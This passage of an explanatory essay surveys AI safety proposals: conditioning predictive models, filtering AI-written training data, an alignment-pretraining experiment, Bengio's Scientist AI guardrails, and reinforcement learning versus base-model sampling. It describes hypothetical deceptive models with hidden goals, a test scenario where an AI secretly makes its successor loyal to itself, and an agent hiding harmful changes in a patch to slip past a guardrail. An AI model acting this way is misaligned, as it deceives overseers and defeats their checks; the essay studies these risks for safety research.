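The protection disappears when the user asks for a reward that the model has never seen. Suppose the records contain scores from 0 to 10 and the user asks for 50. P(c) is then close to zero, so the limit of 1/P(c) is too high to offer much protection. The model might ignore the number or treat it as an error. It might also infer an author far more capable than anyone in the records, or one who had tampered with the scoring. Typing a larger number takes no effort, which is why Hubinger and colleagues consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary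 reinforcement learning when used carelessly.

Decision transformers learn by prediction, as base models do, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained model is still a predictor of the world. If developers add the reward records after pre-training and the records look nothing like the earlier text, the model could generalise in some other way. Hubinger and colleagues did not test any of this.

### Removing what AI systems wrote

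To keep AI authors out of the predictions, developers could delete all AI-written text from the training data. The model would still learn that AI systems exist from what people write about them. But the data would contain none of those systems' outputs, and the model might learn that its "camera" records only what people write. Hubinger and colleagues hope that such a model would never predict an AI author, even for a year when AI is widespread.

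Their first objection is that filters miss some AI-written pages. A single such page in the data is enough to contradict the rule "never predict an AI's text", so training would favour some other rule. If the model instead learns how often AIs write pages, the number missed also matters. Suppose 24% of web pages contain AI text, as estimated for August 2026, and a filter removes 99% of those pages and no others. Of every 100 original pages, 76 human ones and 0.24 AI ones remain. This cuts the odds of an AI author by a factor of 100, to about 1 to 317. If the quality of the requested work then multiplies those odds by 1,000, the probability of an AI author is still about 76%, compared with 99.7% without the filter.

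The AI-written pages that get past a filter would be the ones that most resemble human writing, so the model could learn that AI authors are rare but write just like people. Developers could instead keep the AI text and label it, which would teach the model the difference explicitly, but undetected pages would then be labeled "human".

It is also hard to know what a model will infer from a gap in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem for a broader use of filtering, in which developers delete whatever makes the desired condition implausible. For example, developers who wanted the model to predict a world without advanced AI could remove every report about it. The model might infer that nobody had built any. But if the data still contained chipmakers' share prices and complaints about the electricity that data centres use, the model might infer that someone had removed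 the reports. It would then predict filtered data from a world with as much AI as before.

Hubinger and colleagues consider one objection perhaps fatal, and it would apply even to a perfect filter. A malign AI trying to influence a predictor could persuade or pay people to write its message. A model that had learned to predict only human writing could still predict that text, because a human would have written it. People already publish ideas from AI systems in their own words, so the line between human and AI text is unclear even without deception.

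### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most thorough recent experiment on filtering removed text about AI, regardless of who wrote it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave like the AI in them. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each:

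- an unfiltered version;
- a filtered version, trained after a list of blocked terms had removed most discussion of AI, along with about 9% of the documents;
- a version with extra documents about AI systems behaving badly;
- a version with extra documents about AI systems facing the same temptations and behaving well.

The extra documents made up about 1% of the data. Other language models wrote them, in forms ranging from research papers to film plots.

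The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one acceptable and one harmful choice. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and measured how often it favoured the harmful choice. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks, and the extra documents covered the situations in the article questions but not the textbook ones.

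| Version, before fine-tuning | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped much more than the filter did, and they helped almost as much on situations the documents had not covered. Using them with the filter gave about the same result as using them alone. The bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

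Choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect confusion rather than a tendency towards harm. The gap between 45% and 51% is hard to interpret for the same reason. The 9% is far enough from chance to show that the model had learned a preference, at least about which answer to choose.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four versions in the same way, on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the harmful choice 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%, so the effect of pre-training had lasted. But the model trained on text about bad AI now did better than the unfiltered one. This should not have happened if such text simply taught a model to predict that AI behaves badly. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour in pre-training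 may make that behaviour easier to remove by fine-tuning.

Developers may not need to train a new model from scratch. With the good examples added only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout. Adding the examples lowered the average score on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

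This is good evidence that pre-training data can change what a small model predicts an AI assistant will do. It is little evidence about whether a model can learn never to predict an AI, because the questions told the model that it was an AI, and the most successful version was trained on millions of AI-written documents. That version's success supports a different strategy, which is to accept that the model will predict an AI and try to make that AI better.

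The models were also too weak for long tasks in which they could act on their choices, and their fine-tuning did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use heavily. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training has more influence on larger models trained on more data, but nobody knows whether making good examples 1% of the data would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger. A capable model could learn which answers people approve of without behaving accordingly, and a two-choice test would not reveal this.

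### Stopping the data at a fixed year

Developers can avoid having to detect AI-written text by using only documents from before such text was common. Hubinger and colleagues propose training a model on data up to some past year and asking it only about the time between that year and the present.

An early cutoff lowers the probability the model assigns to a malign AI already existing. In the earlier example, where the disaster has a probability of 0.01%, making an existing malign AI a hundred times less likely would lower the malign share from 91% to about 10%.

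The same restriction helps with self-fulfilling predictions, since a forecast can't change the past. But it helps only if the model treats the period it is predicting as over. A model whose data end in 2015 might make predictions as if it were still 2015 and people would act on them.

Even with an early cutoff, the model has evidence of at least one later event, its own creation. It might treat this as fixed and steer every predicted history towards it, bringing back the AI that the cutoff was meant to exclude. It also can't determine exactly when it was built, so it might place itself inside the period it is predicting. If it predicts that similar models will exist in that period, it might infer that their outputs will match its own and choose a prediction that would come true if they all made it. Such a prediction would usually be self-fulfilling only in the imagined world, but Hubinger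 and colleagues worry that a capable model could find one that is also self-fulfilling in the real world. They therefore still want to condition on a world with no powerful AI.

This approach makes developers give up all the text written since the cutoff, and users can ask only about a limited period. A model with data up to 2015 could predict about eleven years of research, starting from a time before modern language models existed. An earlier cutoff gives a longer period and an even lower chance of AI, but it leaves the predicted researchers with less to build on. Hubinger and colleagues suggest assembling large datasets now for use in future models. Collections from before 2022 would be especially useful because AI text has spread quickly.

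Small models with much earlier cutoffs already exist. The Ranke-4B models, built for historical research, have four billion parameters and were trained on about 80 billion tokens of text written before fixed years, the earliest being 1913. That is less than a sixth of the data that Tice and colleagues used for a model nearly twice the size. The 1913 version can answer questions somewhat as a person of that year might, without the influence of the First World War. But its answers are predictions of what people wrote in 1913. Getting research out of such a model would require it to predict decades that its training data doesn't cover.

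Later knowledge can enter even a collection of old books. A catalogue may give a reprint with a modern introduction the date of the first edition. Libraries preserve and scan the works that later generations considered important, so even correctly dated text reflects some hindsight. Developers who turn the model into a chat assistant may also train it on examples written by present-day people or AI systems. A few such leaks may not matter to a historian, but they could be a problem for conditioning if the model infers from them that its data come from a later world that contains AI.

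The proposal also requires models to write about years later than their training data, which current ones mostly fail to do. To train this ability, Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. But if there are long gaps between the documents, the model gets few examples. If the gaps are short, it is trained only to predict a short way ahead, and being able to predict the next day well might not enable it to predict the next ten years.

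### Asking about an altered past

It may seem easier to train a model on everything and then ask it about a past that went differently. A user could tell a model trained on data up to 2022 that a nuclear war broke out in 2020, and ask what researchers wrote in the following decades. This approach keeps all the training data, allows much longer periods, and lets the user choose events that would have stopped AI development.

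A model whose data stop in 2019 can treat a war in 2020 as possible, but a model with data up to 2022 was trained on millions of pages from 2021 in which no such war had taken place. The condition contradicts its training data, and Hubinger and colleagues list several ways it might interpret the mismatch. It could treat the condition as a request for an alternative history, as fiction, or as a sign that a deceptive AI has tampered with the record. Only the first would give the user what they wanted, and the last is the danger they were trying to avoid.

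The model might also assign such a high probability to the real history that its output returns to that history, describing a war in the first paragraph and the ordinary events of 2021 in the second. In that case, users could condition the model only on small changes to the past.

Hubinger and colleagues propose testing this with text that was almost certainly in a model's training data. Researchers could take a passage from a physics textbook, change the number of dimensions of space to seven, and have the model continue it. The model might reproduce the original textbook, write science fiction, or work out the correct physics for seven dimensions. Experts can check the physics, which they can't do for a history that never happened. Success would show that a model can reason from a changed premise, but an altered physics problem contains much weaker evidence of tampering than an account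 of a war that contradicts the rest of the training data.

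## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to report what is true

A model can learn from a source label who wrote a page, but not whether the page is true. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a predictor that outputs the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model outputs the probability that someone writes it. He and his colleagues proposed this predictor, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported his argument that people don't need AI agents to get the benefits of AI.

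### What people write and what is true

The diamond in the vault shows the difference. Suppose a guard looks at the camera picture every night and usually writes "the diamond is safe". With invented numbers, a predictor considers three possibilities:

- the diamond is in its place (90%);
- a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the camera (8%);
- a thief has taken it and left the stand visibly empty (2%).

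The guard writes the sentence 99% of the time when the picture shows a diamond, and never when it shows an empty stand. The probability that the guard writes the sentence is then 97%, while the probability that the diamond is safe is 90%, or 92% once the guard has written it.

Suppose a record also shows that the vault door opened at 3 a.m. If the door opens then on half of the nights with a theft and on 1% of other nights, the probability that the diamond is safe falls to 18%. But a guard who never sees the door record will still write the same sentence the next night with a probability of 99%. A language model that predicts the guard's report should output 99%, even if it has worked out that a theft is likely, while a Scientist AI asked whether the diamond is safe should output 18%. If the thief had falsified the record to show that the door stayed shut, the Scientist AI's honest answer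 would be about 96%, because it can't do better than its evidence.

Bengio, Oliver Richardson and colleagues set out the current version of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would first use an automated process, which they call contextualisation, to rewrite most of the training text as records of communication acts, stating who said what and when. One of their examples is a record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results would appear as plain facts.

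Outside mathematics and science, the model's data would then contain few plain facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a source makes a claim, the model considers the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why the source made it. If a chemical compound has a property, that one fact can explain why many people wrote about the property in different places and languages. Estimating once whether the compound has the property should give a more compact explanation than treating every report separately.

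Source labels, such as the domain names that Gao and colleagues added, also record where a text came from, but a model trained with them still predicts only text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that a model trained to explain claims has no incentive to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour described in its training text. It cites an Anthropic finding that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to show it. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that this effect can be small.

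If contextualisation worked, it would remove a central limit on conditioning. Users of an ordinary predictor can condition only on what people would observe, but users of a Scientist AI could condition on facts. They could ask how likely a treatment is to work given that the published trials were honest. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the model could still predict text, by estimating the probability that a passage continues with a certain word. In principle, users could then ask what researchers would write given that no malign AI exists, a condition they can't set with an ordinary text predictor. But so far, Bengio and colleagues have published only requirements for contextualisation, not a procedure for doing it.

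### Averaging over explanations

The 2025 proposal has a world model, which generates causal explanations of the data, and an inference machine, which uses those explanations to estimate the probability of an answer. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. If someone asks about a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely the sketch is to be right, and how likely the conjecture is to be true if the sketch is right and if it is wrong.

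If z stands for one possible explanation and X for the statement in question, the answer is

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summing over every z

The 97% for the guard's sentence is an average of this kind over the three possibilities in the vault. Real questions have far too many explanations to list, so the Explainer samples small sets of them and the system averages the results. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a generator checked by a neutral estimator. The Explainer can propose far-fetched explanations because the Predictor sets their weight in the average.

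The Predictor can also answer directly, without explanations, and after good training both routes should give the same probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that if they don't, the answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. The paper examines whether today's leading language models already have this consistency without special training. Earlier results give some reason for doubt, since o1-mini often failed a related check. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both routes can give the same wrong probability.

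### Keeping goals out of the predictor

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues say an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. They want a highly intelligent system that can only output probabilities and has no goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. They accept that a base language model has no goals in this sense. But it can write what a person with goals would write, and software can carry that out.

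The training rules described in the section on share prices are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals by accident. The 2026 paper also mathematically defines consequence-invariance, the property of not favouring any outcome. If we swap future outcomes that are equally likely given the evidence, the predictor's answers should swap in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a rise equals whatever the predictor announces, if that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could keep the number near 5 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. Consequence-invariance rules this out. Up and down are mirror images, so a predictor that announces a 75% chance of a rise at 3 must announce a 75% chance of a fall at −3, and at 0 it must announce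 50%.

But a predictor that always pushed the number back towards 0 would pass, because that behaviour stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues haven't analysed.

### What the theorem guarantees

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the data. The posterior gives only one answer to any question, so a system that gives it cannot choose answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues infer that more computing power should make a Scientist AI safer, because it brings the system closer to the posterior. But no real network will match the posterior exactly, and the remaining errors might happen to be dangerous.

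Their main theorem concerns these imperfect models. Group all possible models by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the important claims are the assumptions that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly.

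Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Scientist AI that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Scientist AI might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of models made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of models making all of them would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale.

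If a model had a hidden goal of causing the harm, its errors would not be independent, because all 10,000 would have the same cause. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model might also be a simple way of predicting well. In the invented example about pre-training, a deceptive model was four times as likely as a true predictor. If the same ratio held within a group of models with equal loss, R would be about 80% and the theorem would offer no protection.

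Bengio and colleagues reply that training has to include the safety questions, so errors on them would raise the model's loss, and that nothing in training rewards the harmful pattern. This reply works well against goals that come from rewards, but less well against a goal that arises because it helps make the predictor compact. The table shows how much the guarantees depend on such assumptions.

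| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the mathematical model |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved if training converges on the posterior |
| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model | Proved if C and R are small |
| Plain-language statements mean what users intend | Assumed, with informal arguments |
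| The ideal system remains safe over a long series of answers | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, which may be wrong. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Scientist AI could miss it. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or several Scientist AIs interacting.

The simulation argument might also apply to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting assumptions that favour short descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does, so a short program that simulates our world could gain influence over the predictions. They reply that people could find such an explanation by asking the system how it accounts for its data. They add that a posterior that gave high probability to a malicious agent would also give high probability to harm, so the system would withhold more answers. But simulators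 who wanted people to build a dangerous machine could make the machine work well in the simulation, and the posterior would then give a low probability that it causes harm.

### Testing hypotheses and blocking harmful actions

A researcher could give the system measurements and ask for competing explanations, with a probability for each. The probabilities would help the researcher choose experiments, since the most useful ones are those where the most probable explanations predict different results. People could do the laboratory work, so the system wouldn't need to act.

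The other main use is as a guardrail, which estimates the harm another AI's action would cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger set of checks, gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. People would first have to say which harm they want to avoid, such as a hospital losing access to its records. The Predictor would then estimate the probability of that harm with and without the patch.

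The 2026 paper states the rule for releasing the system's own answers, but it works in the same way for an action, provided there is a safe alternative to fall back on. If H is the harm and α is the threshold, the guardrail blocks the action when

logit P(H | action) − logit P(H | no action) ≥ α

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose α is 0.7, which is about the value for a doubling of the odds. If the patch raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the difference is 1.1 and the guardrail blocks it. If the patch raises the probability from 10% to 15%, the difference is only about 0.46, so the guardrail allows it, even though it adds 25 times as many percentage points of risk. Developers would therefore need a stricter threshold wherever the risk is already high.

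Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 100 actions raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09 and the effects added up, every action would pass a threshold of 0.1, but the odds of harm would grow by a factor of about 8,100. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole series a limited risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

A single probability also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes using a range of probabilities and basing the decision on the upper end, so that the system can allow an action, block it or defer the decision.

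An agent may also try to get around the guardrail, for instance by hiding a harmful change in a patch that looks useful. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

### Can a model learn which statements are true?

The contextualised data would show whether the guard wrote "the diamond is safe", but usually not whether the diamond was safe. The guard's belief explains the sentence at least as well as the diamond's safety does, so a model could learn to take "the diamond is safe" to mean "a careful guard would think so". It would answer correctly whenever people can check, but after the theft with the screen it would give a probability of about 99% when the right answer is 18%.

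Bengio and colleagues reply that facts generally cause beliefs, so a model must represent the facts as well as the beliefs to explain its data well. A statement also has to fit many kinds of evidence at once, including measurements, translations and contradictory reports. In the vault, the door record would count against the diamond being safe without changing what the guard believes, so the model can explain the data better if it represents the diamond's safety and the guard's belief separately. The reply is convincing where the data include such measurements, but much less so for people's intentions or for a deception that left no trace in the training data.

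Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption that needs testing. They suggest checking whether a model's probabilities change when someone translates or rephrases a statement, and whether the model answers differently when asked if a statement is true and when asked if people say it. *Represented but misread* gives some cause for concern, because it found that ordinary language models' internal activity distinguished AI text from human text, but their answers didn't reflect the difference.

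They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so they don't claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In a talk called *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that this limitation is acceptable for safety because the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

No published experiment appears to have tested this on a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper is entirely theoretical. LawZero's research page describes one experimental study, which used existing Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models read a certain sentence, and the models could identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but not to whether contextualisation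 works or a guardrail predicts harm well.

### Planning inside the predictor

A Scientist AI also has to decide what to think about, so Hubinger and colleagues' worry that a predictor could run a harmful program while looking for an answer applies to it too. The Explainer does much of this deciding, so the worry applies to it as much as to the Predictor.

If a component chooses what to look up, Bengio and colleagues would reward it only for making the predictions more accurate, not for its effects on the world. The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a long plan. If a hidden planner influenced an answer through the Explainer's statements, people could inspect those statements.

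These measures make a hidden planner less likely and easier to find, but a planner inside the network's own calculations might never appear in the statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue from the theorem that such a planner would still need a rare pattern of coordinated errors to cause harm. This argument again depends on R being small.

### Competing with agents and becoming one

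An AI that can't run experiments, search for information or use tools would be much less useful than one that can. Bengio and colleagues would put these abilities in separate software, called the Scaffold, which queries the Predictor and follows rules that people can read. They also argue that training the Predictor needs no more data or computing power than training an ordinary language model, and could use the same kinds of network. They call this an engineering requirement and haven't verified it.

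LawZero began with far fewer resources than the leading AI companies. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that it had $30 million in funding and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. The 2025 proposal includes a quicker version, in which developers fine-tune an existing model to serve as a guardrail. The theoretical guarantees wouldn't apply to this version, because it would start from a model that has already learned to imitate people.

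Someone could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger in their 2025 proposal. They would use a second Scientist AI as a guardrail to block harmful requests, but they say technical measures can't be enough without security, laws and international agreements. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that they haven't thought through the consequences of success. The danger of someone turning the predictor into an agent supports this objection, since a more accurate predictor would also make a more capable agent, and whoever controlled the system could remove the guardrail.

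Bengio now also sees conversion as an opportunity. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said Bengio believes developers can turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This would answer the objection that customers want agents. Wiblin said critics doubt the approach would be that technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late. The 2026 theorem can't settle the dispute because it covers only the Predictor behind its guardrail and explicitly excludes the safety of agents built on top of it.

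## A smaller model used fully or a larger model used only as a predictor

The sceptic who listed objections under Hudson's post of April 2024 also objected to the timing. Suppose a future model, which the sceptic called GPT-6, could make AI safety research ten times faster if developers used every method of getting the most out of it, including reinforcement learning. Suppose also that conditioning gets less out of the same model, so that only a larger GPT-8 could give the same speed-up through conditioning alone. Developers who relied on conditioning would have to agree not to use GPT-6 in the ordinary way and wait for GPT-8. But GPT-8 would be much smarter and, in the sceptic's view, much more dangerous, so waiting would make things worse even if everybody kept to the agreement.

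The model names were placeholders, so the abilities of OpenAI's real GPT-6 don't settle the argument. The argument depends on how much less useful a model is when used only as a predictor, and on whether a larger model used that way is more dangerous than a smaller one used fully.

Hudson mostly accepted the criticism for the models of 2024 and agreed that larger models are riskier, but he expected people to build them anyway. He thought larger models would bring problems that hardly affected those of 2024, such as hacked cameras, forecasts that change the outcomes they predict, and deceptive alignment. He wanted researchers to work on these problems whatever people used the models for. If the researchers succeeded, people could also use predictors to reduce other dangers.

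The sceptic was asking which method to use on an existing model, and Hudson was asking what to prepare for, so both can be right. A laboratory could use GPT-6 as fully as it can while some of its researchers study how a much stronger predictor might fail. But this gives conditioning a much smaller role than Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because people would study the failures of predictors without relying on conditioning for the research itself.

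Waiting for GPT-8 could mean losing useful research. If it arrived two years after GPT-6, a tenfold speed-up during those two years would produce as much research as twenty years at the old pace, and some of that research could make GPT-8 safer. The loss would be smaller if researchers conditioned GPT-6 while they waited. If that made them three times faster, they would have six years' worth of research by the time GPT-8 arrived. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of gradual use, starting with weak predictors and asking for more as the models improved.

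### What reinforcement learning adds

The best evidence on whether conditioning gets less out of a model comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

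The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, so the average score on a first attempt rises from 1% to 25%. But in 128 attempts, the base model has a 72% chance (1 − 0.99^128) of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves one and never solves the other. Training therefore lowers pass@128 from about 72% to about 50%.

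A model could also reach a correct number by luck given enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck seems to explain little of the result. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

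Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, added new abilities, though. These findings support Hubinger and colleagues' guess that fine-tuning mostly directs abilities the base model already has. But Yue and colleagues tested models that are small by today's standards, and expected that training on longer tasks, or much more training, might add new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can already take a model beyond its base version.

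If the base model has the ability, conditioning might bring it out. But making 128 attempts is only more useful than making one if somebody can recognise the good attempt. A program can do this for a mathematics answer, but nobody has such a program for alignment research, so readers would have to pick out the sound paper themselves.

In theory, the right condition could get more out of a base model than reinforcement learning does. If training with a KL penalty gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best possible model approaches the base model conditioned on being correct as the penalty weakens. This conditioned model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest, so it would solve every problem that the base model can solve at all, on the first attempt. Real training falls far short of this. Yue and colleagues tested six training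 algorithms, and with each one the trained model solved far fewer problems on its first attempt than the base model solved in 256 attempts. But a user can't write a prompt that imposes the condition "this answer is correct", because they can only write that somebody marked it correct.

### Getting more from a base model without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reinforcement learning without training the model at all. Their method favours texts to which the base model already gives a high probability. If P(x) is the probability of a whole text x, the method aims to produce it with probability

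P(x)^α / Z

where α is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model could write any one of seven texts. Six begin with "A" and have a probability of 10% each, and one begins with "B" and has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most likely first letter gives "A", because those six texts have a combined probability of 60%. With α = 4, the text beginning with "B" gets a weight of 0.4^4 = 0.0256, while the other six together get 6 × 0.1^4 = 0.0006. The method therefore chooses "B" about 98% of the time, because it favors the most probable whole text over the most probable first letter.

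Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible text. Instead, a program writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a randomly chosen point, and tends to keep the new version if it is more probable. This is slow, but later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, got a speedup of up to 12.6 times by rewriting mainly where the model was uncertain.

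Karan and Du found that a base model sampled this way did about as well on a single attempt as one trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better. If this were true in general, it would undermine the sceptic's premise, because developers could get the same work out of GPT-6 without changing it.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result on harder problems. The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and AIME is a harder American competition for strong secondary-school students.

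| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, likeliest token at each step | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Karan and Du's method helped a little on the easier problems, but on AIME it was no better overall than always taking the most likely token. Long answers seem to be part of the reason. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Zhang and colleagues tried only one main setting of the method and limited every answer to 8,192 tokens, so a better version might do more, but on these problems it did not replace reinforcement learning.

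### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in an answer the training made a difference. They ran both models together, and when both had the same most likely next token, the base model generated it as usual. Otherwise, the program used the trained model's choice. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but this recovered most of the gain from training.

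| Method, on 120 AIME problems | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own likeliest token wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| The same, with the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and making the base model start with the same word recovered about a third of the gain. This is the simplest form of conditioning, in which the user fixes one observed word and the model predicts the rest. The result shows that a very short prompt can bring out a good deal of hidden ability.

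But the researchers found the word by looking at what the trained model wrote, not by considering what it implies about an author, so the condition works without anyone knowing what it means. The later choices contributed even more than the opening, and a user can't put them all in a prompt beforehand because they depend on what the model has written so far. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", but these did not give the same benefit. The combined method does not avoid reinforcement learning, because it needs the trained model at every step.

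The sceptic's premise therefore holds in these experiments, but the gap may be smaller than the jump from GPT-6 to GPT-8 suggests. Zhang and colleagues also tested a base model with eight billion parameters, twice the size of the first. Without reinforcement learning, it solved 20.0% of the 2024 AIME problems and 20.8% of the 2025 ones, only slightly less than the smaller model with training. On MATH-500 it scored 76.0%, well below the smaller model's 84.4%. Doubling the size made up for most of the missing training on the harder AIME problems but less than half of it on MATH-500. These are small models from one family, and companies train their leading models much more heavily, so we can't use these results to estimate how much extra size would make up for missing training at the scale of GPT-6.

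### How much of the training is prediction

Hubinger and colleagues say a safer method can fail to compete because it is too hard to build or because the finished system is too weak. If pre-training uses most of the computing, as they claimed, any developer of a language model has already done most of the computing needed to build a predictor.

The claim was reasonable in early 2023. It is less secure now because companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning during 2025, as Marks and colleagues noted. The share of computing is also a poor measure of what a developer would lose by skipping the final stage of training, since that stage may add much more or much less than its share suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training nearly doubled the AIME score by changing a small fraction of the tokens.

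How much a developer loses also depends on whether fine-tuning leaves the model a predictor. If it does, Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to lose little by conditioning, since they would use almost the same techniques and only choose their conditions more carefully. If fine-tuning turns the model into an agent, developers would have to stop fine-tuning or change it substantially, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that this could make the method uncompetitive. They propose testing whether some prompt can make a base model do whatever its fine-tuned version does, and the word "Alright" is a small step towards such a prompt. If one is found, developers could get the benefits of fine-tuning without having to trust the theory that it is a kind of conditioning.

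### The handicap of reasoning like a person

Language models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps. Hubinger and colleagues explain that, if the model is a predictor, this helps for two reasons. The steps make it more likely that the text's author is a careful reasoner, and they divide one hard prediction into many easier ones, which lets the model use more computation. A user can get both benefits while still asking the model to predict a human author.

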